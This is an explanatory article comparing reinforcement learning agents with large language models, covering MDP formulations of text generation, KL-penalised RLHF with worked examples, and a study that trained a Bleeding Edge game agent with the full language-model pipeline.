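# Analogies between reinforcement learning agents and large language models, and where they fail

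## Reinforcement learning agents, language models and the comparison between them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers call the program an agent, and have built agents that play Go and video games and control robots. A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models trained further to answer questions and follow instructions.

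Researchers often compare reinforcement learning agents with language models. Some describe a language model as a kind of decision-maker. Some want to train game characters and robots the way companies train chatbots, and some expect that methods that align chatbots with human wishes will also align agents. These ideas need different evidence, but they are easy to confuse because they share a vocabulary.

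### A game character

When a program controls a video game character in place of a player, the state is the full condition of the game at one moment, including everything off screen. The program receives only an observation, which here is the picture on the screen. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent in *Bleeding Edge*, a team game for the Xbox. An opponent outside the camera's view is part of that game's state but not of the observation. An action is one setting of the controls. The agent takes in pixels ten times a second and outputs commands for a gamepad with twelve buttons and two joysticks.

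A reward is a number that scores what has just happened, such as 1 when the character reaches a launch pad and 0 at all other times. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that turns the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. That rule is a complete policy, since a policy can involve a neural network or a plan but needs neither. In Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, a policy can be a lookup table or an extensive search. A trajectory is one complete run of observations and actions, for instance from when the character appears until it reaches the pad or runs out of time.

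Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that trajectories with a high total reward become more likely. In the classic version the policy starts out random, and in a large game random button presses almost never earn a reward. Jelley and colleagues regard learning from scratch as usually infeasible in modern console games. The alternative is imitation learning, in which engineers record people playing and train a network to predict what the player did next. This method, known as behaviour cloning, is close to how a language model learns.

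### A chatbot

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A sampling procedure picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The starting text is the prompt, and the added tokens are the response.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a vast, largely unselected body of text, most of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not necessarily answer questions. Lambert prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about Jeb Bush, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 trained further by the research institute Ai2, names Bush,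 gives his dates in office and stops.

Most of that difference comes from later stages. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers train the base model on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically questions with good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, is trained to predict those preferences as a score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards responses that score well. Engineers usually add a KL penalty to keep the model's probabilities from moving too far from where they started. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this procedure in 2022, using roughly 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage.

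Lambert traces the modern form of RLHF to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, in which people compared short clips of agents playing Atari games. Laboratories began applying the method to language models in 2019. So when researchers propose to train agents like language models, they are partly proposing a method that was used on agents first, now preceded by pretraining and fine-tuning.

The recipe has also changed since 2022. Tülu 3 used about a million instruction examples and a million preference pairs, then a short run of reinforcement learning in which a program checked whether the answer was correct. Several newer models were distilled from separately trained specialists; Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used nine. Anyone who says that agents should follow "the language model recipe" therefore has to specify which version. The proposals discussed below mostly refer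 to the older one.

### What corresponds to what

Jelley and colleagues set out the comparison stage by stage, and the table follows their account.

| Language model | Game character |
|---|---|
| Next token | Next action |
| Prompt | First observation |
| Response | Trajectory |
| Text corpus | Recorded behaviour, such as human play |
| Rater's comparison of two responses | Game designer's comparison of two trajectories |

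Whether a token counts as an action is partly a matter of convention. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) treats each token as an action, while Lambert, in describing RLHF, treats the whole response as a single action that ends the episode. Both choices give a workable decision problem, but if the whole response is one action, the model has no later steps to plan.

A response resembles a trajectory less closely than it seems to, because it contains only tokens the model produced, whereas a trajectory alternates between the character's actions and what the game sends back. When a model writes an essay, the next situation is always the old text plus one more token, so nothing is left to chance once the model has chosen that token. *Neglected Free Lunch* notes that this no longer holds once users reply, tools return results or an environment responds. In this respect, a chatbot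 that searches the web is more like the game character than a chatbot that only writes is.

### Three claims

The descriptive claim is that a language model is a policy. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) defend this claim in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, where they call language models "learnable policies" and describe pretraining as behaviour cloning on web text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also places the language model inside the agent, where it chooses actions based on feedback, and adds that a second language model can stand in for the environment. In *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, Turner makes the claim more carefully. He says the network becomes a policy, meaning a mapping from observations to probabilities over outputs, only once someone also fixes the sampling procedure.

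Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and co-author of the textbook mentioned above, is the best-known critic of the comparison. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argued that language models mimic people and have no goal of their own, since predicting a token changes nothing in the world. Patel replied that pretraining resembles reinforcement learning over a very short horizon, because the model guesses a token and is adjusted after the guess is compared with the actual token. Sutton answered that ordinary life never supplies such data, because nobody tells an agent the correct action.

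Sutton has a reasonable point about how the two kinds of system learn, but it does not refute Turner's narrow form of the descriptive claim, because a policy, like a lookup table, does not need a goal. In the same conversation, Sutton himself described the next token as the model's action, not as a prediction of what the world will do in response. He rejects the stronger claim that such a system can properly be called an agent.

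*Predictive Minds* (2023) reports a view among AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, that a language model is a simulator that reproduces the processes behind its training text. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) takes a middle position, that a model can simulate goal-directed behaviour in some contexts, and that it then has beliefs and goals only in the sense that a robot's motion planner has them. Both views are compatible with calling the model a policy, but they differ from Sutton's view, and to some extent from each other, on what kind of policy it is.

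The prescriptive claim that engineers should train agents the way they train language models does not follow from the descriptive claim. A system can have a policy, as a thermostat does, without being a sensible candidate for pretraining.

Liu, Lou and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious case for the comparison in *Position*, a paper for the ICML machine learning conference. They predict that "foundation agents", generally capable agents for both physical and virtual worlds, will transform decision making as language models transformed work with text. Such an agent would use one representation for observations, actions and rewards, and one policy interface for tasks as different as robotics and healthcare. Their roadmap is to collect or generate interactive data on a large scale, pretrain the agent on that data without reward labels, adapt it to particular tasks, and finally have it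 draw on a language model for world knowledge and human values.

For this last step, Liu and colleagues want to bring in a model that has already learned human preferences, rather than use RLHF. Jelley and colleagues applied every stage of the recipe to a game character and trained the agent itself against a reward model. The two proposals could fail for quite different reasons.

Liu and colleagues describe three obstacles. Language consists of high-level abstractions, while cameras and joint sensors produce low-level data. Almost any linguistic task can be framed as text in and text out, but decision problems differ in their actions, their dynamics and what counts as success. Finally, an agent has to choose good actions in a changing environment, which takes more than producing plausible content.

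In their own small case study, they pretrained a network of 55 million parameters on five simulated control tasks and five Atari games, then fine-tuned it on one new control task and one new Atari game. They report a single training seed, make no comparison with other methods and leave out the language model step, so the study shows at most that the first two steps can run. In place of a text corpus, they used recordings of other reinforcement learning agents made while those agents were still learning, so reinforcement learning had already solved much of the problem before pretraining began.

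Sutton also disputes this claim, and his objection is stronger here than against the descriptive one. He thinks imitation is the wrong place to start because no action is right without a goal, and prior knowledge then has nothing to be about. Patel countered that imitation lets a model sometimes answer correctly, which gives reinforcement learning something to work on. He cited the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics resembles planning, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned from experience. He granted that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but said that in practice it always had been. That argument rests on the field's history, so later experiments could overturn it. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he put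 language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, which is milder than calling them a dead end.

The inferential claim is that findings about alignment in one kind of system hold for the other. Liu and colleagues rely on a strong form of it when they call current language models "inherently human-aligned" and expect agents that incorporate them to make decisions in keeping with human values. The word "inherently" is hard to defend because, by their own account, models acquire that alignment through fine-tuning on human instructions and preferences, and the preferences mostly concern text. They also warn that language models sometimes state falsehoods, and that an agent with a safety-critical job could act on one.

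Turner criticises a related habit of drawing conclusions from the word "agent". Researchers were calling trained policies agents by 1995, long before deep learning, so the name is not evidence about what a modern network computes. He considers it an open empirical question whether RLHF makes a language model more inclined to plan and pursue goals. He leans towards thinking that reinforcement learning combines pretrained abilities to pursue goals, but he warns that a model with only pretraining is not safe by default.

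One commenter on his post still saw reason to expect real differences, because next-token prediction corrects a model at every token, whereas a reward that arrives only at the end of a long task leaves much more room for training to produce internal goals that nobody chose. If that is right, a result about a pretrained chatbot might not hold for an agent that learned from sparse rewards, even though both are policies.

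### Game worlds, simulated robots and physical robots

An embodied agent perceives and acts through a body in a simulated or physical world. Its policy has no body and, as another commenter on Turner's post observed, is only a function until someone runs it repeatedly with its inputs and outputs connected to a game or a robot. Which objections to the comparison apply depends on what the policy is connected to.

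A game character is software, and its designers intend to use it in the same game it was trained in. Its mistakes result in a lost match, and online games can record human play as part of their normal operation. Practice can be slow because many modern games have to run in real time to draw the picture. Jelley and colleagues recommend games as a safe test bed whose lessons "may generalize" to robotics, but that generalization has not yet been shown.

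A simulated robot obeys an approximation of physics. In the DeepMind Control Suite, the source of Liu and colleagues' control tasks, actions are continuous quantities instead of button presses. Data are plentiful if another agent can generate them. But researchers often study a simulated robot as a stand-in for a physical one, and then the simulation's accuracy matters in a way it doesn't for a game character, which will only ever act in the game.

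Practicing with a physical robot takes real time and wears out hardware, and a mistake can injure someone. Liu and colleagues name robotics and self-driving as areas where interactive data may be scarce or expensive. Vision-language-action models such as RT-2 start from a pretrained model of images and text and train it further on robot demonstrations, so that knowledge from the web makes up for some of the missing experience. Sutton and his colleague Khurram Javed doubt that any fixed stock of knowledge is enough. They argue in their "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations.

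That hypothesis applies strongly to a household robot but hardly at all to a game character confined to one map. Similarly, the complaint that agents have no data source comparable to the web's text is strong for physical robots but weak for a popular online game. Sutton's complaint about the missing goal is also much weaker for a game that keeps score, although no score measures whether a character plays in the style its designer wanted.

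## The shared mathematics: text generation as a decision process

Researchers describe household robots, game characters and chatbots in the notation of the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a sequence of choices. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward for each step. It also has a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain any information from the past that affects what happens next.

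The policy π and the transition rule p together fix how likely any trajectory τ is. Lambert writes this probability as a product:

$$p_\pi(\tau)=\rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The first factor is the probability of the starting state. The π factors come from the policy, and the p factors come from the environment. Training can change only the π factors.

### Each token as an action

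Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, formulate text generation as an MDP in which each token is an action and the state is all the text so far, including the prompt. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) uses the same construction and specifies that an episode ends when the model emits an end-of-sequence token. The process then enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves and in which there is no further reward. The final token's reward is the score of the whole response, every earlier token's reward is 0, and there is no discounting.

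Suppose a model answers a request for a colour with "dark blue". If each word is one token, the response takes three actions, counting the token that ends it. If the model gives these actions probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the whole response has probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.054. Adding a token to a text always succeeds, so the p factors all equal 1 and drop out of the calculation. For a robot, the same calculation would also need the probability that the gripper closes as commanded and that the cup doesn't slip, which nobody knows exactly.

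### The whole response as one action

Lambert's alternative treats a complete response as one action, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. In a contextual bandit, named after slot machines, a player sees some context, pulls one arm and collects a payoff, and then the round ends. Here the prompt is the context and each possible response is an arm. Lambert justifies this treatment on the grounds that prompts come from a fixed dataset, so a response does not affect which prompt comes next.

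*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) finds that treating each token as an action is equivalent to treating the whole response as one action when the discount factor γ is 1. The total reward is the same either way, and the logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. With γ below 1, the two are no longer equivalent. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives after 500 tokens is discounted to less than 1% of its value, so training would favour short answers for no good reason.

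Some researchers conclude that the token-level version is reinforcement learning in appearance only. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) says a "common misconception" arises because the RLHF objective can be written to look identical to the general reinforcement learning objective. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that deterministic transitions, a state that holds the full history, and a single reward at the end reduce the process to a bandit problem. It also argues that GRPO, a popular algorithm that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt, then amounts to a form of supervised fine-tuning on filtered outputs.

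They are right about the objective, since the same policy is best under both views. But an algorithm can still use the individual tokens. Classical RLHF estimates after each token how well the finished response will score, even though its reward model scores only complete responses. Rafailov and colleagues call this mismatch an "interesting contradiction".

A game character cannot use the bandit shortcut at all, unless it commits to every button press in advance and ignores the screen.

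### Predicting the next step

Pretraining and behaviour cloning minimise the same loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicted the recorded data:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. In pretraining, $a_t$ is the token that came next, and in behaviour cloning, the button the player pressed. A step adds 0.69 to the loss if the network gave that token or button a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave only 0.01. Statisticians call minimising this loss maximum likelihood estimation, and Zhang and colleagues describe pretraining as behaviour cloning on this formal basis.

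The formula does not specify which items count as actions. Behaviour cloning takes the observations as given and predicts only what the demonstrator did, whereas pretraining predicts every token, so a model trained on the transcript of a conversation learns to produce the question as well as the answer. The distinction between observations and actions matters again when a language model starts to act in an environment. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, train models on text adventures and household tasks, and they compute the loss only on the model's own commands, not on the environment's tokens.

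The loss also depends only on what people happened to do. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a log that pairs screenshots with mouse clicks. A program can learn from the log where people tend to click, but it has to try clicks itself to learn reliably what they cause. A related confusion arises when a model treats its own past actions as evidence about the world.

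### Learning a score from comparisons

For the reward model, researchers usually assume that people choose between two responses according to the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other one, the model says

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives 0.73. The training loss is $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, so the network pays little when it already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin and a lot when it ranks the pair confidently the wrong way round.

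The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the formula's result, so a score of 3 on one prompt may not mean the same as a score of 3 on another.

For agents, the same model applies to whole trajectories, with the sum of the rewards at each step replacing the single score. Rafailov and colleagues assume that both trajectories start from the same state. This is easy to arrange with text, because the same prompt can be used twice. A game may be able to restart from a saved position, but people can return a physical robot and the objects around it to their starting state only approximately. For any of these systems, the fitted score is only an estimate of what people want, so optimising it too strongly in training leads to over-optimisation.

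### Reward with a penalty for moving away

The last stage of RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, which is zero when the new policy matches the reference policy and grows as the two diverge. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty.

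Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or shares it among the responses tied for first place. They call this distribution collapse, and cite earlier work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code in which outputs lost fluency and variety. A better reward function doesn't prevent it, because even a perfect one would still have a maximum.

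With the penalty, the problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Each response's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The reward is 1 for A and 0 for the others, and β is 0.5. The factor for A is exp(1/0.5) = exp(2), or about 7.39, and the factor for B and C is exp(0) = 1. Multiplying each reference probability by its factor gives about 1.48, 0.5 and 0.3. Dividing these by their sum, 2.28, gives new probabilities of about 0.65, 0.22 and 0.13. The table shows the same calculation for two other values of β.

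| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference probability | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| New probability, β = 5 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| New probability, β = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| New probability, β = 0.1 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

B and C earn the same reward, so their probabilities stay in the ratio of 5 to 3 throughout. At β = 0.5, leaving the policy unchanged gives an objective of 0.2. Moving all the probability to A earns the full reward of 1 but incurs a penalty of 0.8, so the objective is slightly below 0.2. The optimal policy gives 0.41.

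*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof that no other policy does better. Rearranging the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second can never rise above zero, which it reaches only when π equals π*.

If we add a fourth response, D, with a reference probability of 0 and a reward of 100, its new probability is 0 × exp(200) / Z, which is 0. The penalty leads to the same result, because any positive probability for D would make the KL term infinite.

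Real networks rarely assign an exact zero, but a tiny probability has nearly the same effect. If D had a reference probability of one in a trillion, it would need a reward of about 13.5 just to become as likely as B. Training would also have to sample D before D's reward could have any effect.

This matters for agents whenever the best move never appeared in the demonstrations. A pretrained starting point spares the agent a long random search, as Sang and colleagues stress, but behaviour missing from the prior becomes very hard to reach, even if it would score highly.

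The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion with a sufficiently flexible network, but actual runs often stop earlier. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the policy has moved a set distance. It adds that PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, already has a term that limits each update.

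### The Bayesian reading

The solution has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which a prior multiplied by a likelihood and rescaled gives a posterior. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and the trained model as an approximation of the posterior. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, the solution is exactly the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive.

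Subtracting 1 from every reward makes the worked example fit this reading without changing the final probabilities. The likelihoods are then 1 for A and about 0.135 for B and C, and Bayes' rule gives 0.65, 0.22 and 0.13 as before. This reading also suggests a way to get the same distribution without training, which is to draw responses from the reference model, keep every A, and keep each B or C with a probability of 0.135. Korbak and colleagues treat such filtering and KL-penalised training as two methods for approximating one target. Their view distinguishes two kinds of failure, choosing the wrong target and approximating the right one badly.

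They also draw a stronger conclusion, that reinforcement learning is not an adequate formal framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximising reward without the KL term leads to collapse, while Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a KL divergence in the opposite direction and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. They therefore credit the success of RLHF to distribution matching.

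This is persuasive for a chatbot, where variety is part of what people want. It is weaker for a robot that has found one reliable way to pick up a cup and loses nothing by always using it. Korbak and colleagues concede that in translation and summarisation, too, one may care mainly about the best output, though they still see benefits in keeping the full distribution. They also admit that their account doesn't yet explain some regularities in RLHF experiments, such as the average reward rising roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

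### The model as a Q-function

In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the total future reward to expect from taking a certain action in a certain state and acting optimally afterwards. When the objective includes a KL penalty, the optimal policy at each step is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\exp\!\big((Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta\big)$$

where V* is the value of the state, which here just makes the probabilities add up to 1. A language model computes its token probabilities in the same way. It produces a raw number called a logit for each token, and a softmax function exponentiates the logits and rescales them. Rafailov and colleagues therefore argue that any language model's logits are an optimal Q-function for some reward in the token-level MDP.

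The result can't show that a model has goals, because it establishes only that the model is optimal for some reward. A network with random parameters also has logits, so it too is optimal for some reward, and the paper notes that such a reward may not be well-behaved.

It is useful for seeing what preference training has changed. In the worked example, β log(π/π_ref), which compares the new and old probabilities, is 0.59 for A and −0.41 for B and C. The gap is exactly 1, the original difference in reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) relies on this equality. It puts these log ratios into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of the scores and trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

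Rafailov and colleagues show that the log ratios are also meaningful for individual tokens. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, then changed a job offer in a correct summary from $38,000 to $250,000 and an entry-level position to a management one. Both errors stood out in the token scores, although the training data contained only preferences between whole summaries. Rafailov and colleagues inspected a handful of examples and describe the evidence as an early sign.

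The second test used a search for likely responses that kept several candidate continuations at once. With five candidates, the summaries won 10 to 15% more often in comparisons judged by GPT-4. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and won less often.

According to the paper, the Q-function reading doesn't generally hold in continuous spaces. A game controller with twelve buttons allows a finite number of actions, much as a language model's vocabulary does. A robot arm that takes exact joint angles has infinitely many possible actions unless engineers first divide the angles into bins.

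### Hidden state, chance and acts that cannot be undone

Once a model uses tools, its text no longer contains the whole state. Researchers then use a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP). *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives a full definition for language model agents. At each turn the environment is in a state $s_t$ that the agent cannot see. It emits an observation $o_t$ with some probability, and the agent chooses an action from the history so far:

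$$a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h_t),\qquad h_t=(o_1,a_1,\ldots,o_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t)$$

The environment then moves to a new state, again with some probability, and returns a reward.

Wang and Ammanabrolu illustrate this with the text adventure TextWorld. The agent types "go south" and reads that it is in front of a garden, while the game also tracks the rooms and objects the agent can't see. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, and it solved 88% of games with two rooms and three objects but 51% of games with eight rooms and twelve objects. Larger worlds hide more from the agent but are also harder in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hidden state. The formulation also assumes that each action has a fixed result, which is reasonable for a text adventure but much less so for a web search or a robot.

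The unit of action changes too. *Agent Lightning* (2025) treats everything the model writes in one call as a single action, and Wang and Ammanabrolu assign each turn's reward to the token that ends the command. The model receives no outside input during a turn, so treating each token as an action is still equivalent to treating the whole response as one action, but only until the environment replies at the end of the turn.

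In *Agent-R1*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe an environment that builds each new context by its own rule and may summarise or drop earlier turns, so even the history may not be the old text with new text added. They also warn that systems which store a conversation as text and convert it back into tokens for training can end up with different tokens from those the model produced.

Both cases, however, can have a reward that comes only at the end. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) gives its tool-using and coding agents one reward per episode, for completing the task. Other designs add rewards along the way, for instance when a program passes a test.

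Randomness in the environment causes a less obvious problem for the KL-penalised solution. *Agentic Monte Carlo* states the result for whole trajectories, and the last step of its proof sets the trained distribution equal to the target. A flexible enough model can match the target when generating plain text, because it controls every factor in the product that gives the text's probability. A robot may not be able to match it, because the probability of a trajectory also depends on how the environment responds, which the robot doesn't control.

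Suppose a robot can snatch a cup, which earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, or lift it slowly, which always earns 0.6. The reference policy chooses each action equally often, and β is 0.1. Applied to trajectories, the formula puts about 96% of the probability on a successful snatch, but no policy can achieve this because half of all snatches fail. The policy controls only the choice of action, so the exponent must use each action's average reward. The correct policy then snatches about 27% of the time and lifts slowly the other 73%.

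Zhang and colleagues separate outputs that are only text from actions that gather information or change a physical or simulated environment. An MDP can represent an irreversible action as a move to a state from which the agent can't return. Text is irreversible in that sense too, since the model never deletes a token, but a program can discard a bad response before anyone reads it, while a robot can't discard an attempt in which it dropped a glass. Filtering relies on being able to discard responses, and so does GRPO when it samples many responses to one prompt.

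The KL penalty offers limited protection here because it measures only how far the probabilities have moved. If training raises the probability of dropping the glass from 0.1% to 1% and scales down all the other probabilities proportionally, the KL divergence is only about 0.014, compared with 0.47 for the change from the reference policy to the β = 0.5 solution in the worked example. The harm from a broken glass or a deleted file counts only if the reward includes it.

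## The language model pipeline applied to a video game agent

Jelley and colleagues trained an agent to control a character in *Bleeding Edge* using the whole language model pipeline, from pretraining to reinforcement learning against a reward model. They describe their study as the first to apply every stage to an agent that works directly from the screen, although other researchers had already used human feedback on imitation-trained agents in simulated worlds. They presented the study at a workshop of the 2024 Reinforcement Learning Conference, then revised it in December 2025 into a position paper on how engineers should train agents in general. The experiment and its numbers come from the 2024 version.

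### One jumppad out of three

In *Bleeding Edge*, two teams of four compete. On the map Jelley and colleagues used, each team begins on its own launch island. A player appears at one of four starting points and runs to one of three jumppads, which are ramps that throw the character to the main island. Each pad leads to a different area, so players vary their choice based on where their opponents are. A network that imitates those players will use all three pads.

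Jelley and colleagues wanted an agent that always went to one chosen pad. An efficient run takes about ten seconds, or 100 actions. An agent pressing random buttons never reached a pad, so reinforcement learning from scratch would have had almost nothing to reinforce. Imitation learning gets the agent to a pad but doesn't train it to prefer the chosen one. Jelley and colleagues compare the imitation-trained agent to a base language model, which has plenty of knowledge but often gives unhelpful responses.

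### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The game's servers saved replays of matches so that players could rewatch them. Players agreed to the recording in the game's licence agreement, and a data-sharing agreement with the game studio covered the replays' use in this research. The researchers extracted 71,940 individual trajectories from 8,788 matches recorded between September 2020 and October 2022, totalling 9,875 hours, or 1.12 years of continuous play. They did not select for skill, but they removed the moments when a player touched no control.

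The policy is a 103-million-parameter transformer based on GPT-2's design. An image encoder turns each frame, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, into a vector. The transformer reads the last 32 frames and outputs probabilities for the next controller setting. The two joysticks each have a horizontal and a vertical axis, and each axis is divided into 11 bins. Together with the 12 buttons, that allows about 60 million combinations, far more than the number of tokens in a language model's vocabulary. The network therefore has 16 outputs, one for each button and joystick axis, instead of a single output covering every combination.

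Thirty-two frames cover only about three seconds. If the first observation corresponds to a prompt, the prompt drops out of this agent's context about a third of the way through its response, whereas a chatbot normally has the whole question in context while it answers.

Jelley and colleagues ran the base model 1,000 times in the live game, always with a character called Ninja. The model reached a pad in 56% of runs and favoured the middle one, as human players did. The researchers attribute many of the failures to distribution shift. The recordings included thirteen characters, often in customised outfits, and showed an opening animation before the player ran to a pad, whereas the test runs began with no history.

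For supervised fine-tuning, they picked 300 successful trajectories from the same recordings, 100 for each pad. Each featured Ninja, lasted about ten seconds and ended when the character reached a pad, for a total of less than an hour of play. The fine-tuned agent reached a pad in 89% of runs and used all three about equally.

To test whether pretraining helped, the researchers trained a new network of the same size on the 300 trajectories alone. It failed in about 20% of runs, compared with about 10% for the pretrained agent. It also used the pads less evenly, reaching the left one in fewer than 10% of runs, while the pretrained agent did so in over 30%. Smaller networks trained on the same 300 trajectories failed much more often.

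So pretraining halved the failure rate. But the network trained without the 9,875 hours still reached a pad in about 80% of runs, compared with 56% for the base model. On this task, less than an hour of well-chosen play produced a better agent than a year of unselected play, though the comparison favours the small dataset because its character and routes match the test exactly.

Pretraining should help most in situations that the chosen examples leave out, but there is less evidence for this. Some fine-tuned agents missed a pad, hit the wall behind it, then turned round and went back to the pad. Agents without pretraining kept running into the wall. None of the 300 trajectories contained such a recovery, so the fine-tuned agents had presumably learned it from the larger dataset. Jelley and colleagues show both behaviours in a video on their project page, *Aligning Agents like LLMs*, but they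 call this evidence anecdotal and do not report how often agents recovered.

### A reward model from about 100 comparisons

The fine-tuned agent could reach a pad but had no preference among them. To teach it to prefer a chosen pad, Jelley and colleagues recorded 2,400 of its runs, using 1,000 to train reward models and 1,400 to test them. A program ranked the runs in place of human raters. Runs that reached the chosen pad came first, then runs that reached another pad, then runs that reached none. Within each group, faster runs ranked higher.

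Comparing each of the 1,000 training runs with every other gives almost 500,000 pairs. The researchers also trained reward models on smaller subsets to estimate how much work a human rater would have to do. A set of 100 comparisons can involve as few as 15 separate runs, since 15 runs produce 105 pairs.

Each reward model turned a whole run into one score. The main version passed the frames through the fine-tuned agent's transformer, which stayed fixed, and trained a small network on its outputs. Trained on about 100 comparisons, it matched the program's ranking on over 90% of test pairs. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could label that many comparisons in under an hour. With all 500,000 comparisons, accuracy was close to 100%.

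The alternative reward model replaced the agent's transformer with a random mixture of the pixel values, and it did worse at every dataset size. This supports the language model practice of building the reward model from the policy, because a network that has learned to play already represents much of what matters in a run. But random pixel mixtures are a weak baseline, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent's own transformer was necessary or whether any good pretrained image network would have done as well.

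When the right pad was the target, the random version became less accurate as it received more comparisons, and ended at about 20%, where guessing would score 50%. Jelley and colleagues suggest that it had learned the wrong preference. Of the runs that reached the right pad, 84% started from the same point at the bottom left of the island, so the model may have learned to reward short runs from there instead of arrival at the pad. This may not be the full explanation, because the test runs came from the same agent and should have had the same imbalance. The imbalance caused more trouble in the next stage.

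### Why the right jumppad stalled

In the final stage, the agent played 9,600 episodes, which took about a day because the game runs in real time. At the end of each episode, the reward model scored the whole run between 0 and 1. The REINFORCE algorithm then adjusted the policy to make the actions in a run more likely in proportion to the run's score, without identifying which actions had contributed to it. The researchers updated the policy after every 16 episodes, 600 times in all, and changed only the small output network that follows the transformer. They also tried a KL penalty but found it unnecessary, probably because an agent with most of its parameters frozen can't move far from its starting policy.

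This worked when the left pad was the target. Even the reward model trained on 100 comparisons made the agent go left consistently, although this took most of the 600 updates. When the right pad was the target, the agent reached it in only about 40% of episodes after a day of training. Jelley and colleagues had expected the same result as for the left pad, since the right pad looked no harder to reach.

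They traced the problem to the fine-tuned agent's routes. Its runs to the left pad had started fairly evenly from all four points, but only 1% of its runs to the right pad had started from the two points on the right-hand side. After fine-tuning, the agent used the three pads roughly equally overall, which had hidden that one route was almost missing.

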